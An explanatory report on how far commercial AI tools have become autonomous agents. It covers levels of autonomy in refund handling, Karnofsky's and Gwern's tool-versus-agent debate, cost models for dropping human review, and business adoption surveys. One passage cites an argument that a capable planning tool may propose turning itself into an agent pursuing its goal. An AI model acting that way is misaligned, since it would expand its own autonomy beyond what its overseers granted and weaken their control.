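# How fast AI tools are becoming autonomous agents: the commercial evidence

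## What counts as a tool, an agent and a conversion

An AI tool gives a person information, advice or a draft, which the person then acts on or discards. An AI agent takes the actions itself over several steps, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Most products of both kinds now run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. The same model can be used in a tool in one product and an agent in another.

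A customer writes to an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. With a tool, an employee pastes the message into a chat assistant, gets a draft reply and a note that the shop's policy allows the refund, then opens the payment system and returns the money. With an agent, the software finds the order, checks the policy and returns the money itself. The two cases differ in who carries out the refund, though the model may produce almost the same text in both.

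Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Where programmers can separate these two steps, they can build either. Karnofsky thought that tools would be much safer and should be the default picture of advanced AI. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets will favour agents.

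Karnofsky's agent was also built to maximise a quantity. Commercial usage has dropped that requirement, so software that issues a refund for a lamp counts as an agent simply because it acts. In the commercial sense, conversion happens when an AI agent takes over work that a person once did with an AI tool.

Engineers use "tool" in a second sense, for a function an agent can call, such as "look up order" or "issue refund". A "tool call" in a developer's records is therefore a step an agent takes, not a use of an AI tool in the first sense.

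### Five levels, from a draft to an unattended refund

Between the drafted reply and the refund that nobody oversees lie several arrangements that firms actually use.

| Level | What the AI does with the refund request | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Drafts a reply | Decides, issues the refund and sends the reply |
| 2 | Proposes the refund, and issues it once a person agrees | Approves or rejects every refund |
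| 3 | Issues refunds within set limits and stops at set checkpoints | Decides the cases that reach a checkpoint |
| 4 | Issues refunds without waiting | Watches, and can stop it |
| 5 | Issues refunds unattended | Nothing at the time; perhaps reads a log later |

Software counts as a tool up to level 1 and as an agent from level 2, because it then carries out the refund itself, though only after somebody clicks. At levels 2 and 3 a human is in the loop, which means a person must approve an action or result before it takes effect. Level 2 requires approval for every refund, and level 3 only for those that reach a checkpoint. At level 4 the human is on the loop, which means the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it.

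Moving from level 1 to level 2 may change little in the shop. An employee who still reads each complaint properly before approving it saves some typing and doesn't have to open the payment system. Larger savings of staff time start at level 3, where some cases never reach an employee.

Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, is a commercial example of level 3. In the refund procedure on Intercom's own page, the agent asks for the order number, retrieves the order from the shop's system and runs fixed code to check that the return window is still open. It then asks the customer to describe or photograph the damage. If the damage is confirmed and the amount is below a threshold, for instance $100, the agent issues the refund through the payment processor. Above the threshold, it collects the same information and hands the case to an employee.

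The shop chooses that threshold. Without changing the model, it can raise the figure until hardly any refund reaches an employee, or lower it until they all do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can run with little autonomy if its makers require it to consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. So a firm that adopts a better model moves up the table only if someone also changes the setting to let it do more on its own.

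Advice to firms mostly favours level 3, at least at first. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds, cancelled orders and payments among the actions that should trigger human oversight, but only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which implies that a firm may later remove the checkpoint. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also wants checkpoints at high-stakes or irreversible actions. It adds that firms should regularly audit the people who approve these actions, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An employee who approves four hundred refunds a day without reading them provides only nominal oversight.

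*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long history of such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as a later case. The scale of Feng and colleagues also has five steps, but it grades the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and only partly matches the table above. Their approver corresponds roughly to level 3. Their observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, spans levels 4 and 5. Collaborator and consultant describe a person and an agent who plan a long piece of work together, so they fit a task like writing a research report better than one like dealing with a broken lamp.

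### What sellers mean by "agent"

In sales material, "agent" can mean anything from level 2 to level 5. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently" within guardrails that humans set. A guardrail could be a rule that a person must approve every payment, or only a cap on the amount, so the description fits all four levels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent, for research purposes, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and leaves open whether a person must approve them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research literature and found no standard definition. Researchers use the word for a system that calls a function, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts its behaviour over time.

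The products vary as much as the definitions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products, using public information and correspondence with the developers. The products covered the whole user-role scale, from those whose users direct every step to those whose users can only watch. Browser agents were near the top of the scale. For example, once users of Perplexity's Comet have sent a request, they cannot easily steer the agent until it finishes. Five of the 30 products offered a "watch mode" for critical actions, which is level 4 in the refund example.

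A single product can also span several levels of autonomy. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which firms use for sales and customer records, require approval by default but can run in the background without it when a change in the data triggers them. Knowing that a firm uses Breeze agents is therefore not enough to tell whether a person approves their actions.

Some products labelled as agents fall below even level 2. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warned buyers of supply-chain planning software about "agent washing", or relabelling conventional automation as agentic. For example, a seller could advertise a "refund agent" that is only a fixed rule for refunding any order under $20, which neither uses nor needs a language model.

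### Buying, using and letting go

"Agent adoption" is used to mean the share of firms that have bought an agent product, the share of work done with it, or the share of work it finishes without a person's approval. These shares can differ widely.

Imagine a shop with 100 staff that handles 10,000 customer requests a month. The shop has bought an agent product and given every employee a login, so access is 100%, and a survey of firms would count the shop as using agents. The agent handles 2,000 requests, or 20%. In 1,700 of these, an employee approves the result or takes over the case. The other 300, or 3% of all requests, go from the customer's first message to the refund without anyone's approval.

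All three figures are correct. The seller could add a fourth, 15%, because the agent finishes 300 of the 2,000 requests it handles. If the shop raised its refund threshold and the 300 became 900, the agent's unapproved share would triple, but the survey answer and the share of requests passing through the product would stay the same. If the agent instead handled 4,000 requests next year and employees approved all the additional ones, usage would double but the 3% figure would not change.

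The last of the three quantities, unapproved work, comes closest to measuring conversion but can overstate it. If the shop has its agent check every parcel's tracking record overnight, a job no employee ever did, unapproved work goes up even though the agent hasn't taken over anyone's work.

Sellers sometimes publish an agent's involvement and resolutions separately. Intercom's *The only helpdesk designed for the AI Agent era* gives one customer's involvement rate for the Fin agent, about 75%, and a separate count of monthly resolutions. Intercom also reports an average resolution rate of 67% for Fin across more than 7,000 customers. If a business had both rates, and the resolution rate covered only the conversations Fin joined, Fin would finish about half of all conversations (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.50). Some of those would be plain answers to questions, with no refund or other change to a record.

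### Products from 2022 to December 2026

Two kinds of tool reached a mass market in 2022. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June, suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November, answered questions in a chat window. Both belong at level 1 because the programmer chose whether to accept each suggestion and the shop employee copied out the reply.

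Researchers soon began testing whether the same models could act, and the early scores were poor. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, report that in WebArena, a 2023 test on working copies of websites, the best agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14% of tasks, compared with 78% for humans. On OSWorld, a 2024 test with ordinary desktop programs, the best agent completed about 12% and humans 72%.

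Agents became products over the following two years. In October 2024, Anthropic released a trial version of computer use, in which the model reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. Its underlying model scored 38% on OSWorld, and OpenAI judged the model too unreliable to automate work on a computer's operating system and recommended human oversight. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files, run tests and return finished changes, also came out in 2025. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

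Use then grew quickly, especially in programming. Anthropic found in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week using it. Many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversation, but by February 2026 Anthropic was describing systems of several agents that ran on their own for hours.

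In December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write and test code, search for information, operate ordinary programs through the screen, and work alone or in large teams. Looking up an order and refunding the price of a lamp is a small job by comparison.

Doing it correctly every time is harder. Zhu and Cai reviewed work up to August 2026 and found much better evidence that agents can now reach more systems than evidence that they complete tasks robustly, recover from errors or stay within their authority. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of a mistake grows with repetition. If an agent handles one refund correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it handles *k* in a row correctly with probability *p*^*k*. At 95% per refund, the chance of handling twenty without a mistake is about 36%. A shop may reasonably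 keep such an agent at level 2 or 3, even if its best work is impressive.

### The evidence and its weak points

Eight kinds of evidence bear on how far conversion has gone.

- Surveys cover the most firms, but respondents decide for themselves what to call an agent.
- Usage records capture what agents did and when people stepped in, but a developer sees only its own traffic and can miss a check that the customer makes afterwards.
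- Revenue and investment figures measure what buyers and investors will put into agent products, whatever level those products run at.
- Prices indicate what sellers charge for, a seat or a finished refund, but leave out the wages of the staff who check the work.
- Studies of practitioners, the people who build and run agents, explain why a person stays in the loop, though usually from small samples of willing participants.
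- Experiments let researchers count successes and failures on whole tasks, mostly in settings they can reset, with no real customer waiting for the money.
- Laws, insurance terms and rules of access set limits on what firms may delegate, and leave open how much more they would delegate without them.
- Company cases follow delegation, and sometimes its reversal, inside one business, but the company largely controls what outsiders learn.

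## The economic argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could remain a tool if calculating the best action were kept separate from carrying it out. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of his critique, includes the example of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. Watson acted as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!*, where it answered questions itself, but it could just as easily list its best candidate answers with a score for each.

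Karnofsky suggested that a tool, which might need to collect more data, could skip particular human reviews once it was clear that those steps worked. It could therefore gain autonomy one tested step at a time. He also considered the objection that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He thought this would be reckless and that security measures should be used to stop them. The rivals he had in mind were teams seeking power through very advanced AI, rather than shops trying to cut the cost of refunds.

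Karnofsky (2016) later changed his mind about whether AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about the dangers. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he recalled guessing that they did, and that the tool-agent distinction might be one of those reasons. His change of mind was about what experts knew, and it left open whether tools could compete with agents in a market.

### Why a person in the loop becomes a cost

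*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies have commercial reasons to turn AI tools into agents, starting with speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, the two together can never trade more than twice as fast as they do now, however fast the program becomes. Gwern calls this "a crippling disadvantage" in high-frequency trading, where fractions of a second matter, so firms keep few people in the loop. He accepts that this is risky, because when software goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

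Later, the person may start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which each player is a person with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program and added value by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

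In Gwern's drone example, the US Air Force found it very hard to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the overseers were becoming rubber stamps. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. A shop whose complaints grow faster than its staff could also drop human approval because nobody has time for it, even if the manager still sees value in it.

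Trading and chess suit Gwern's argument because both produce a clear score quickly. A firm may discover a wrong refund weeks later or never, and if it cannot tell whether its agent or its employees make more mistakes, it has less reason to remove the employees. His aviation example is weaker. He doubts that human pilots make flying safer overall, since human error now causes most accidents, but that statistic leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

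Gwern also claims that buyers want the end result. People open a map program because they want to be somewhere else, and a self-driving car takes them there. The customer with the broken lamp wants the money, and a well-written draft reply is only a step towards it.

His definition of "agent" is broader than the commercial one, however. He includes YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to using a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The work's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But even before the change, no employee approved each recommendation, so this was not a case of a tool becoming an agent in the commercial sense.

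### Whether agents also learn better

Most of the essay argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so a good enough agent should at least match any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that weren't in those games.

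The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed this half of the argument. He agreed that agents would be useful and that people would build them, and did not argue that humans must always stay in the loop. In his view, tools and agents specialise. Training a model to predict fixed data uses computing power much more efficiently than having it act and wait for a reward, so most of a system's intelligence will come from prediction. He put prediction's share of the computing at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. A little further training then turned the predictor into a chatbot, and a similar amount could turn one into an agent that trades stocks.

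If that is right, acting is not what made those models intelligent. But this gives little reason to expect tools to last as products, because a firm that owns a strong tool already has most of an agent and can add the rest comparatively cheaply. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) conflicts more directly with Gwern's position. According to Gwern's summary, it argued that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

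A forum post with a similar slogan, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a separate argument that a tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal may propose turning itself into an agent with that goal. The argument requires a very capable planner but no market or competing firms, so commercial evidence has little bearing on it.

### How a check limits speed

Gwern's trading example applies Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and concerned computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working with AI agents. If a share *p* of a job goes *N* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes *S* times faster:

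*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

However large *N* becomes, *S* stays below 1/(1 − *p*).

If a task takes 100 minutes, 80 for doing the work and 20 for checking it, then *p* is 0.8, so the limit is 5.

| Speed of the work | Time with the check | Time without the check | Gain from dropping the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 28 minutes (3.6 times faster overall) | 8 minutes (12.5 times) | 3.5 times faster |
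| 100 times faster | 20.8 minutes (4.8 times) | 0.8 minutes (125 times) | 26 times faster |
| Infinitely fast | 20 minutes (5 times) | None | No limit |

Before AI, dropping the human check saves a fifth of the total time. Once AI does the rest of the work ten times faster, dropping the check saves more than two-thirds, because the check takes as long as before. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to drop it to grow as models improve, even if the human is as good as ever.

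The table measures elapsed time, which matters a lot in trading and less in a shop that pays by the hour. If the shop counts only staff time, it reaches the limit as soon as AI takes over the work. The employee then spends 20 minutes per task instead of 100, and only shorter or less frequent checks can reduce that further, however fast the model becomes.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to hardware design, adds some cautions. If AI speeds up only a fifth of a job, making that part 20 times faster makes the whole job just 1.235 times faster. Speeding up one step also doesn't always shorten the whole job. A draft that is ready on Tuesday instead of Thursday saves no time if the reviewers meet on Friday. AI can also help with checking, so firms that want more speed can make the check quicker instead of abolishing it. If AI halved the checking time in the example, the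 task would take 18 minutes, making it 5.6 times faster than at the start, and a person would still approve the result.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check also catches mistakes, and a firm that drops it pays for the ones it would have caught. On cost alone, the firm should drop the check when

cost of the check > error rate × share of errors the checker catches × loss per error

Suppose a human check costs $5, the AI makes an error in 2% of cases and the checker catches 70% of the errors. Each check then prevents 0.014 errors on average, so it is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than about $357 (5 ÷ 0.014). If a shop loses the full amount of every wrong refund, a check prevents an average loss of 56 cents on a $40 lamp and $28 on a $2,000 sofa. The shop would therefore let its agent issue refunds up to $357 and send larger ones to an employee. If a better model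 cut the error rate to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to about $1,429, even with no change in wages, law or the shop's attitude to risk.

W. Edwards Deming gave factories much the same rule in 1986 for inspecting parts from suppliers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, because errors in different fields cost different amounts. This version accounts for the errors left after review, so it also covers the chess example. Once reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, a review isn't worth having even if it is free.

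The 70% catch rate in the example is not fixed either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that skimming becomes rational when a missed defect feels remote, even for a reviewer who intends to be careful. Suppose a $1 skim catches 20% of errors. With the same 2% error rate, a firm does best with no check when an error costs less than $250, with a skim between $250 and $400, and with the full $5 check above that. In the middle range, the firm formally has a human in the loop, but the cheapest policy is for that person to barely look before approving.

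Some errors spread. An agent that enters a wrong stock figure may later order lamps on the strength of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the share of actions that an agent should take without review. If errors stay separate, the cheapest choice is all or nothing: review everything when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review nothing. If errors spread, partial review can be cheapest, and the best unreviewed share is

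*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

where *c* is the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and *β* the strength of the spreading. The formula holds when it gives a share between 0 and 1. In the paper's example *h* is a third of *c*, and the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. This is a sound economic reason to stop short of full autonomy, but a fragile one. By the same formula, if a better model brought *h* down from 33% of the review cost to 28%, the firm would do best to review nothing.

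### Which checks go first, and which may stay

When AI does consecutive steps of a job, several human checks may disappear at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to verify the output when AI does a single step, but only the last output when AI does several in a row, so a chain of four steps needs no more checking than a chain of two. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist reads the report but never separately inspects the data search or the analysis.

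A longer chain of steps between checks requires fewer checks but fails more often. If each step is 90% reliable, three steps all succeed 73% of the time, and if each is 99% reliable, 97% of the time. Firms may therefore change little for a while as models improve, then drop several checks at once when a longer chain becomes worthwhile.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns that fit this. They combined lists of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on what people use its model Claude for. The steps that AI performs tend to come one after another, and AI is more likely to perform a given step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A language model put the occupations' tasks in order, which is a weakness, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. The data cover which steps AI performs but include little about who checks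 them. In their economic model the last check always remains, so it predicts fewer approvals rather than none.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the last check to come under pressure too. In their model, cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. They note that the first widely adopted products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer and riskier work is harder to check, so they call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable". Automation also removes the junior jobs in which people learn to check work well.

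They add that firms may drop checks partly because other people bear some of the losses. Suppose a wrong action costs the firm $200 and its customers $1,000. With the earlier figures, a $5 check prevents an average of $2.80 in losses for the firm and $16.80 for the firm and its customers combined. The check costs the firm more than it saves, so the firm drops it unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the customers' losses.

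Other economists expect people to keep more of the decisions. Catalini and colleagues discuss work by Agrawal and colleagues in which human judgement becomes more valuable as tools improve, because a person can adapt while a machine must follow judgements specified in advance. They also cite a 2020 paper by Athey and colleagues in which employees stop making the effort to find things out when AI usually decides, so a firm may keep a person in charge even if the AI predicts better. In the shop, an employee left in charge might notice that all the broken lamps came through one courier.

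Catalini, Hui and Wu answer that the human advantage will shrink as agents learn from more recorded experience. Who is right depends on how much of what an employee knows is ever recorded. A better model makes the employee less necessary if most of that knowledge is recorded, but it may make the employee's contribution more valuable if much of it isn't.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

How much would an economy give up by keeping AI as a tool? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive, especially in research, but only people count as labour. In Agent World, AI agents count as labour too, and firms can add more of them by buying computing hardware. Output *Y* in the two worlds is

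Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωM*))^0.65

where *K* is capital, *A* the level of technology, *L* the number of human workers, *M* the number of AI agents and *ω* the number of average workers that each agent can replace.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, which left Agent World's economy about 3.55 times larger by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pulled the mean gap up to 3.8 percentage points a year, compared with a median of 2.6. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

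Much of this follows from the set-up, as Sytsma acknowledges. The size of the human population holds back Tool World by definition, and agents remove that limit. The model also assumes that:

- each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, and up to ten times as productive
- agents and people are perfect substitutes
- developers have solved the problem of making agents safe
- the change causes no unemployment or unrest, and countries do not compete.

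If people and AI instead need each other to produce anything, growth in Agent World would be much lower. The results are best read as a rough upper bound on the gain to the whole economy. A single shop deciding whether to convert compares only its own savings and losses.

Even with these generous assumptions, the case for agents is not overwhelming. Sytsma calculated that Tool World would be the better choice up to 2045 if its safety and other unmodelled benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on society's aversion to risk. Partial conversion to agents also brought little benefit, since growth took off only in runs where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

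### What would count against the argument

Gwern qualifies his prediction in two ways. He expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and he grants that law, fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once, such as a hacked drone fleet, "may slow or stop" adoption.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) calculates how much less reliable than a chat tool an agent can be and still be the better buy. In its model, the difference in failure rates can be no larger than the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure. If an agent saves $5 of staff time per task and a failure costs $100, it can fail in up to five more cases per hundred than the tool. If a failure costs $5,000, it can fail in up to one more case per thousand.

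These two exceptions make the argument compatible with almost any slow adoption. A bank that still uses tools may be waiting for more reliable agents or for a change in the rules, and Gwern set no date by which economic pressure should have made firms switch. A fair test needs markets where agents are about as reliable as tools and cheaper overall, errors do little harm, and no law prevents the switch. If buyers in such a market stayed with tools for years, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Rising sales of agents would not be enough to confirm it, because a firm can buy an agent and still approve everything it does.

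Gwern's argument and the arithmetic above imply five forecasts that can be compared with what firms do.

1. Buyers will move from tools to agents. Tools that kept their share of spending and use in markets with reliable agents would count against this.
2. Approval will shrink as models improve. If firms hold the same share of actions for a person's approval through several generations of better models, either the cost of checking matters less than Gwern thought or firms value something else that the person provides.
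3. Change will be fastest where checking is the bottleneck and errors are cheap. Refunds for lamps should convert before mortgage decisions do. Equal speed everywhere would suggest that firms are following a fashion.
4. Firms that hold out will lose business to firms that convert. This fails if firms that keep people in the loop also keep their customers and their margins.
5. Brakes such as laws and accidents will delay conversion but not reverse it. A shop may bring back approvals after an expensive mistake, but it should remove them again when a better agent arrives. Firms that went back to tools and stayed there, with better agents on sale, would be evidence against Gwern.

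## Surveys of how many firms use agents

Only surveys cover enough firms to test whether buyers in general are moving from tools to agents. National statistics offices have the best samples, but they mostly count agents together with every other kind of AI. Companies that sell AI software or advice about it run most of the surveys with questions specifically about agents, and their samples are smaller and narrower.

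### The US Census Bureau's survey

The largest survey is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). The Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses of all sizes, splits them into six panels and sends each panel a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026 it added a supplement on AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of roughly 10%. With so many answers, chance error is small. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because firms willing to spend 20 minutes on the form may differ from the roughly 90% that did not answer.

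The main question is whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" over a given two weeks. The Bureau lists machine learning, natural language processing, "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI. The questionnaire mentions agents only as an example of AI, so a bank whose agent moves money and a café owner who uses a dictation app for work would both answer yes.

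According to the Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in this period, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The supplement also asked whether AI had performed a task an employee used to do, supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, or introduced a new task. Of the firms that used AI, 66% chose only the second answer. In a poster on the same data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) add that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number.

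Together, these figures imply that at most 34% of firms that use AI have replaced any tasks, and at most a tenth (0.34 × 0.29) have replaced more than a small number of tasks. That tenth is less than 2% of all firms.

Even the first answer doesn't quite show that a tool has become an agent. If an employee used to write replies to customers and now sends an AI's drafts, the firm could fairly say that AI performs a task the employee used to do, although the AI is still a tool. And a firm whose agent needs an employee to approve every refund might say that the agent only supplements the employee's work.

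Two percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Firms that used AI in more business functions and had spent more on adapting to it were more likely to report cuts. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the economists controlled for those two factors. This is what one would expect if software built into a business function acts autonomously more often than a chat tool does, but the Bureau did not ask which kind firms used.

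Use has grown slowly since then. In *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the Bureau reported that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, with the last reading at 19.8%. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail.

### Official surveys elsewhere, and the one that asks about agents

Statistics offices in other countries also do not clearly separate agents from simpler tools. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) draws on responses from 9,251 of 21,105 randomly sampled businesses, collected in April and early May 2026. Of the respondents, 19.2% had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, and 28.2% of those users had "virtual agents or chat bots". That category includes both agents that issue refunds and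 chatbots that only state opening hours. The share of AI users with "decision making systems based on AI" rose from 5.7% in 2025 to 13.7% in 2026, which may be a sign of agents, although such systems could equally well recommend decisions to a manager.

EU countries use a harmonised questionnaire. The Irish version, the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026*, has one option for AI "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making". Firms therefore tick the same box for automating workflows, which could describe an agent, and for assisting in decisions, which could describe a tool. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, found that 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026. It breaks this figure down by technology, such as large language models, image processing and robotics, but has no category for agents.

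Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, asks about agents separately from other AI. For its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and spoke to the person responsible for technology. They asked whether the firm was using or piloting each of five kinds of AI, including "agentic AI". Of the businesses interviewed, 16% used some form of AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, which is about 1% of all businesses.

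The 1% figure is old for this market and rests on only 59 firms, some of which may have been thinking of older automation. When DSIT's researchers held longer interviews with 100 businesses, few people knew the term "agentic AI" and very few could define it. In the main survey, 13% of the firms with agentic AI said they had used it for more than two years, which would mean they started in early 2023 or before, when hardly any agents of the current kind were on sale.

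DSIT also asked firms that used AI how much people checked what it produced or decided. Of these firms, 67% reported significant human input or checking, and 2% reported none. Since 85% used AI for text and only 7% had agents, the answers mostly describe people checking AI-written text.

Unless surveys include separate questions about agents, official figures could fail to show firms switching to them from chat assistants. If every firm that now uses a chat assistant switched to an agent next year, the share of firms using AI would stay the same. Statistics Canada plans new statistics on business use of AI from 2027, which could fill part of the gap if they include agents.

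### Why estimates of AI use run from 18% to 78%

Even for AI in general, estimates of use in the same country and months differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | About 20,000 firms per round | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
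| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals | Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) in their own job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 senior executives | Seven technologies, including language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles | 78%, weighted by employment |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because of what each survey counts and which firms are in its sample. If a town has nine shops with five workers each and a warehouse with 455, and only the warehouse uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but 91% of its workers are employed by a firm that does. In the United States as a whole, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. They supplied 27% of the answers in the executives' survey and 2% in the Census Bureau's.

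Census figures published since then suggest that firm size explains only a minor part of the gap. Weighting by employment raises the Bureau's estimate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below 78%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the Bureau found 37% using AI, so even a sample of only large firms would not have produced 78%.

Much of the rest probably comes from causes that Allen treats as secondary. A list of seven technologies helps respondents remember what their firm uses, and it includes some, such as robotics, that a manager might not think of as AI. Senior executives may feel pressure to show their firm is keeping up. The person who fills in the Census form may know less about what colleagues use (about one in ten answers "do not know") or may assume the government is interested only in serious use.

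Wording alone can change survey results substantially. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the rate of reported AI use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 12%. By comparison, the rate for all firms had risen by 3.9 points over the previous year.

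Workers tend to report more AI use than firms do. In March 2026, 55% of American workers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The most common tasks were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%) and generating ideas (32%), which are all typical uses of AI as a tool.

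### McKinsey on agents in large and small companies

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, asks about agents directly. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations between 4 May and 8 June. They defined agents as systems that run on large general-purpose models, take real actions, and can plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. Respondents said how far their organisation had got with agents in each business function. The most advanced stage was scaling, meaning that use had moved past pilots and was spreading through the organisation.

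This sample looks very different from the Census Bureau's. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI.

In those large organisations, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. In smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. The share of large organisations with no agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that were already trialling agents.

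However, respondents count as scaling agents even if they do so in only one function, and no single function had more than 12% of respondents scaling them. Within individual industries, the highest figure was 31%, for software engineering in technology companies. McKinsey also defines agents by what they can do, so the definition covers agents that need a person's approval for every action.

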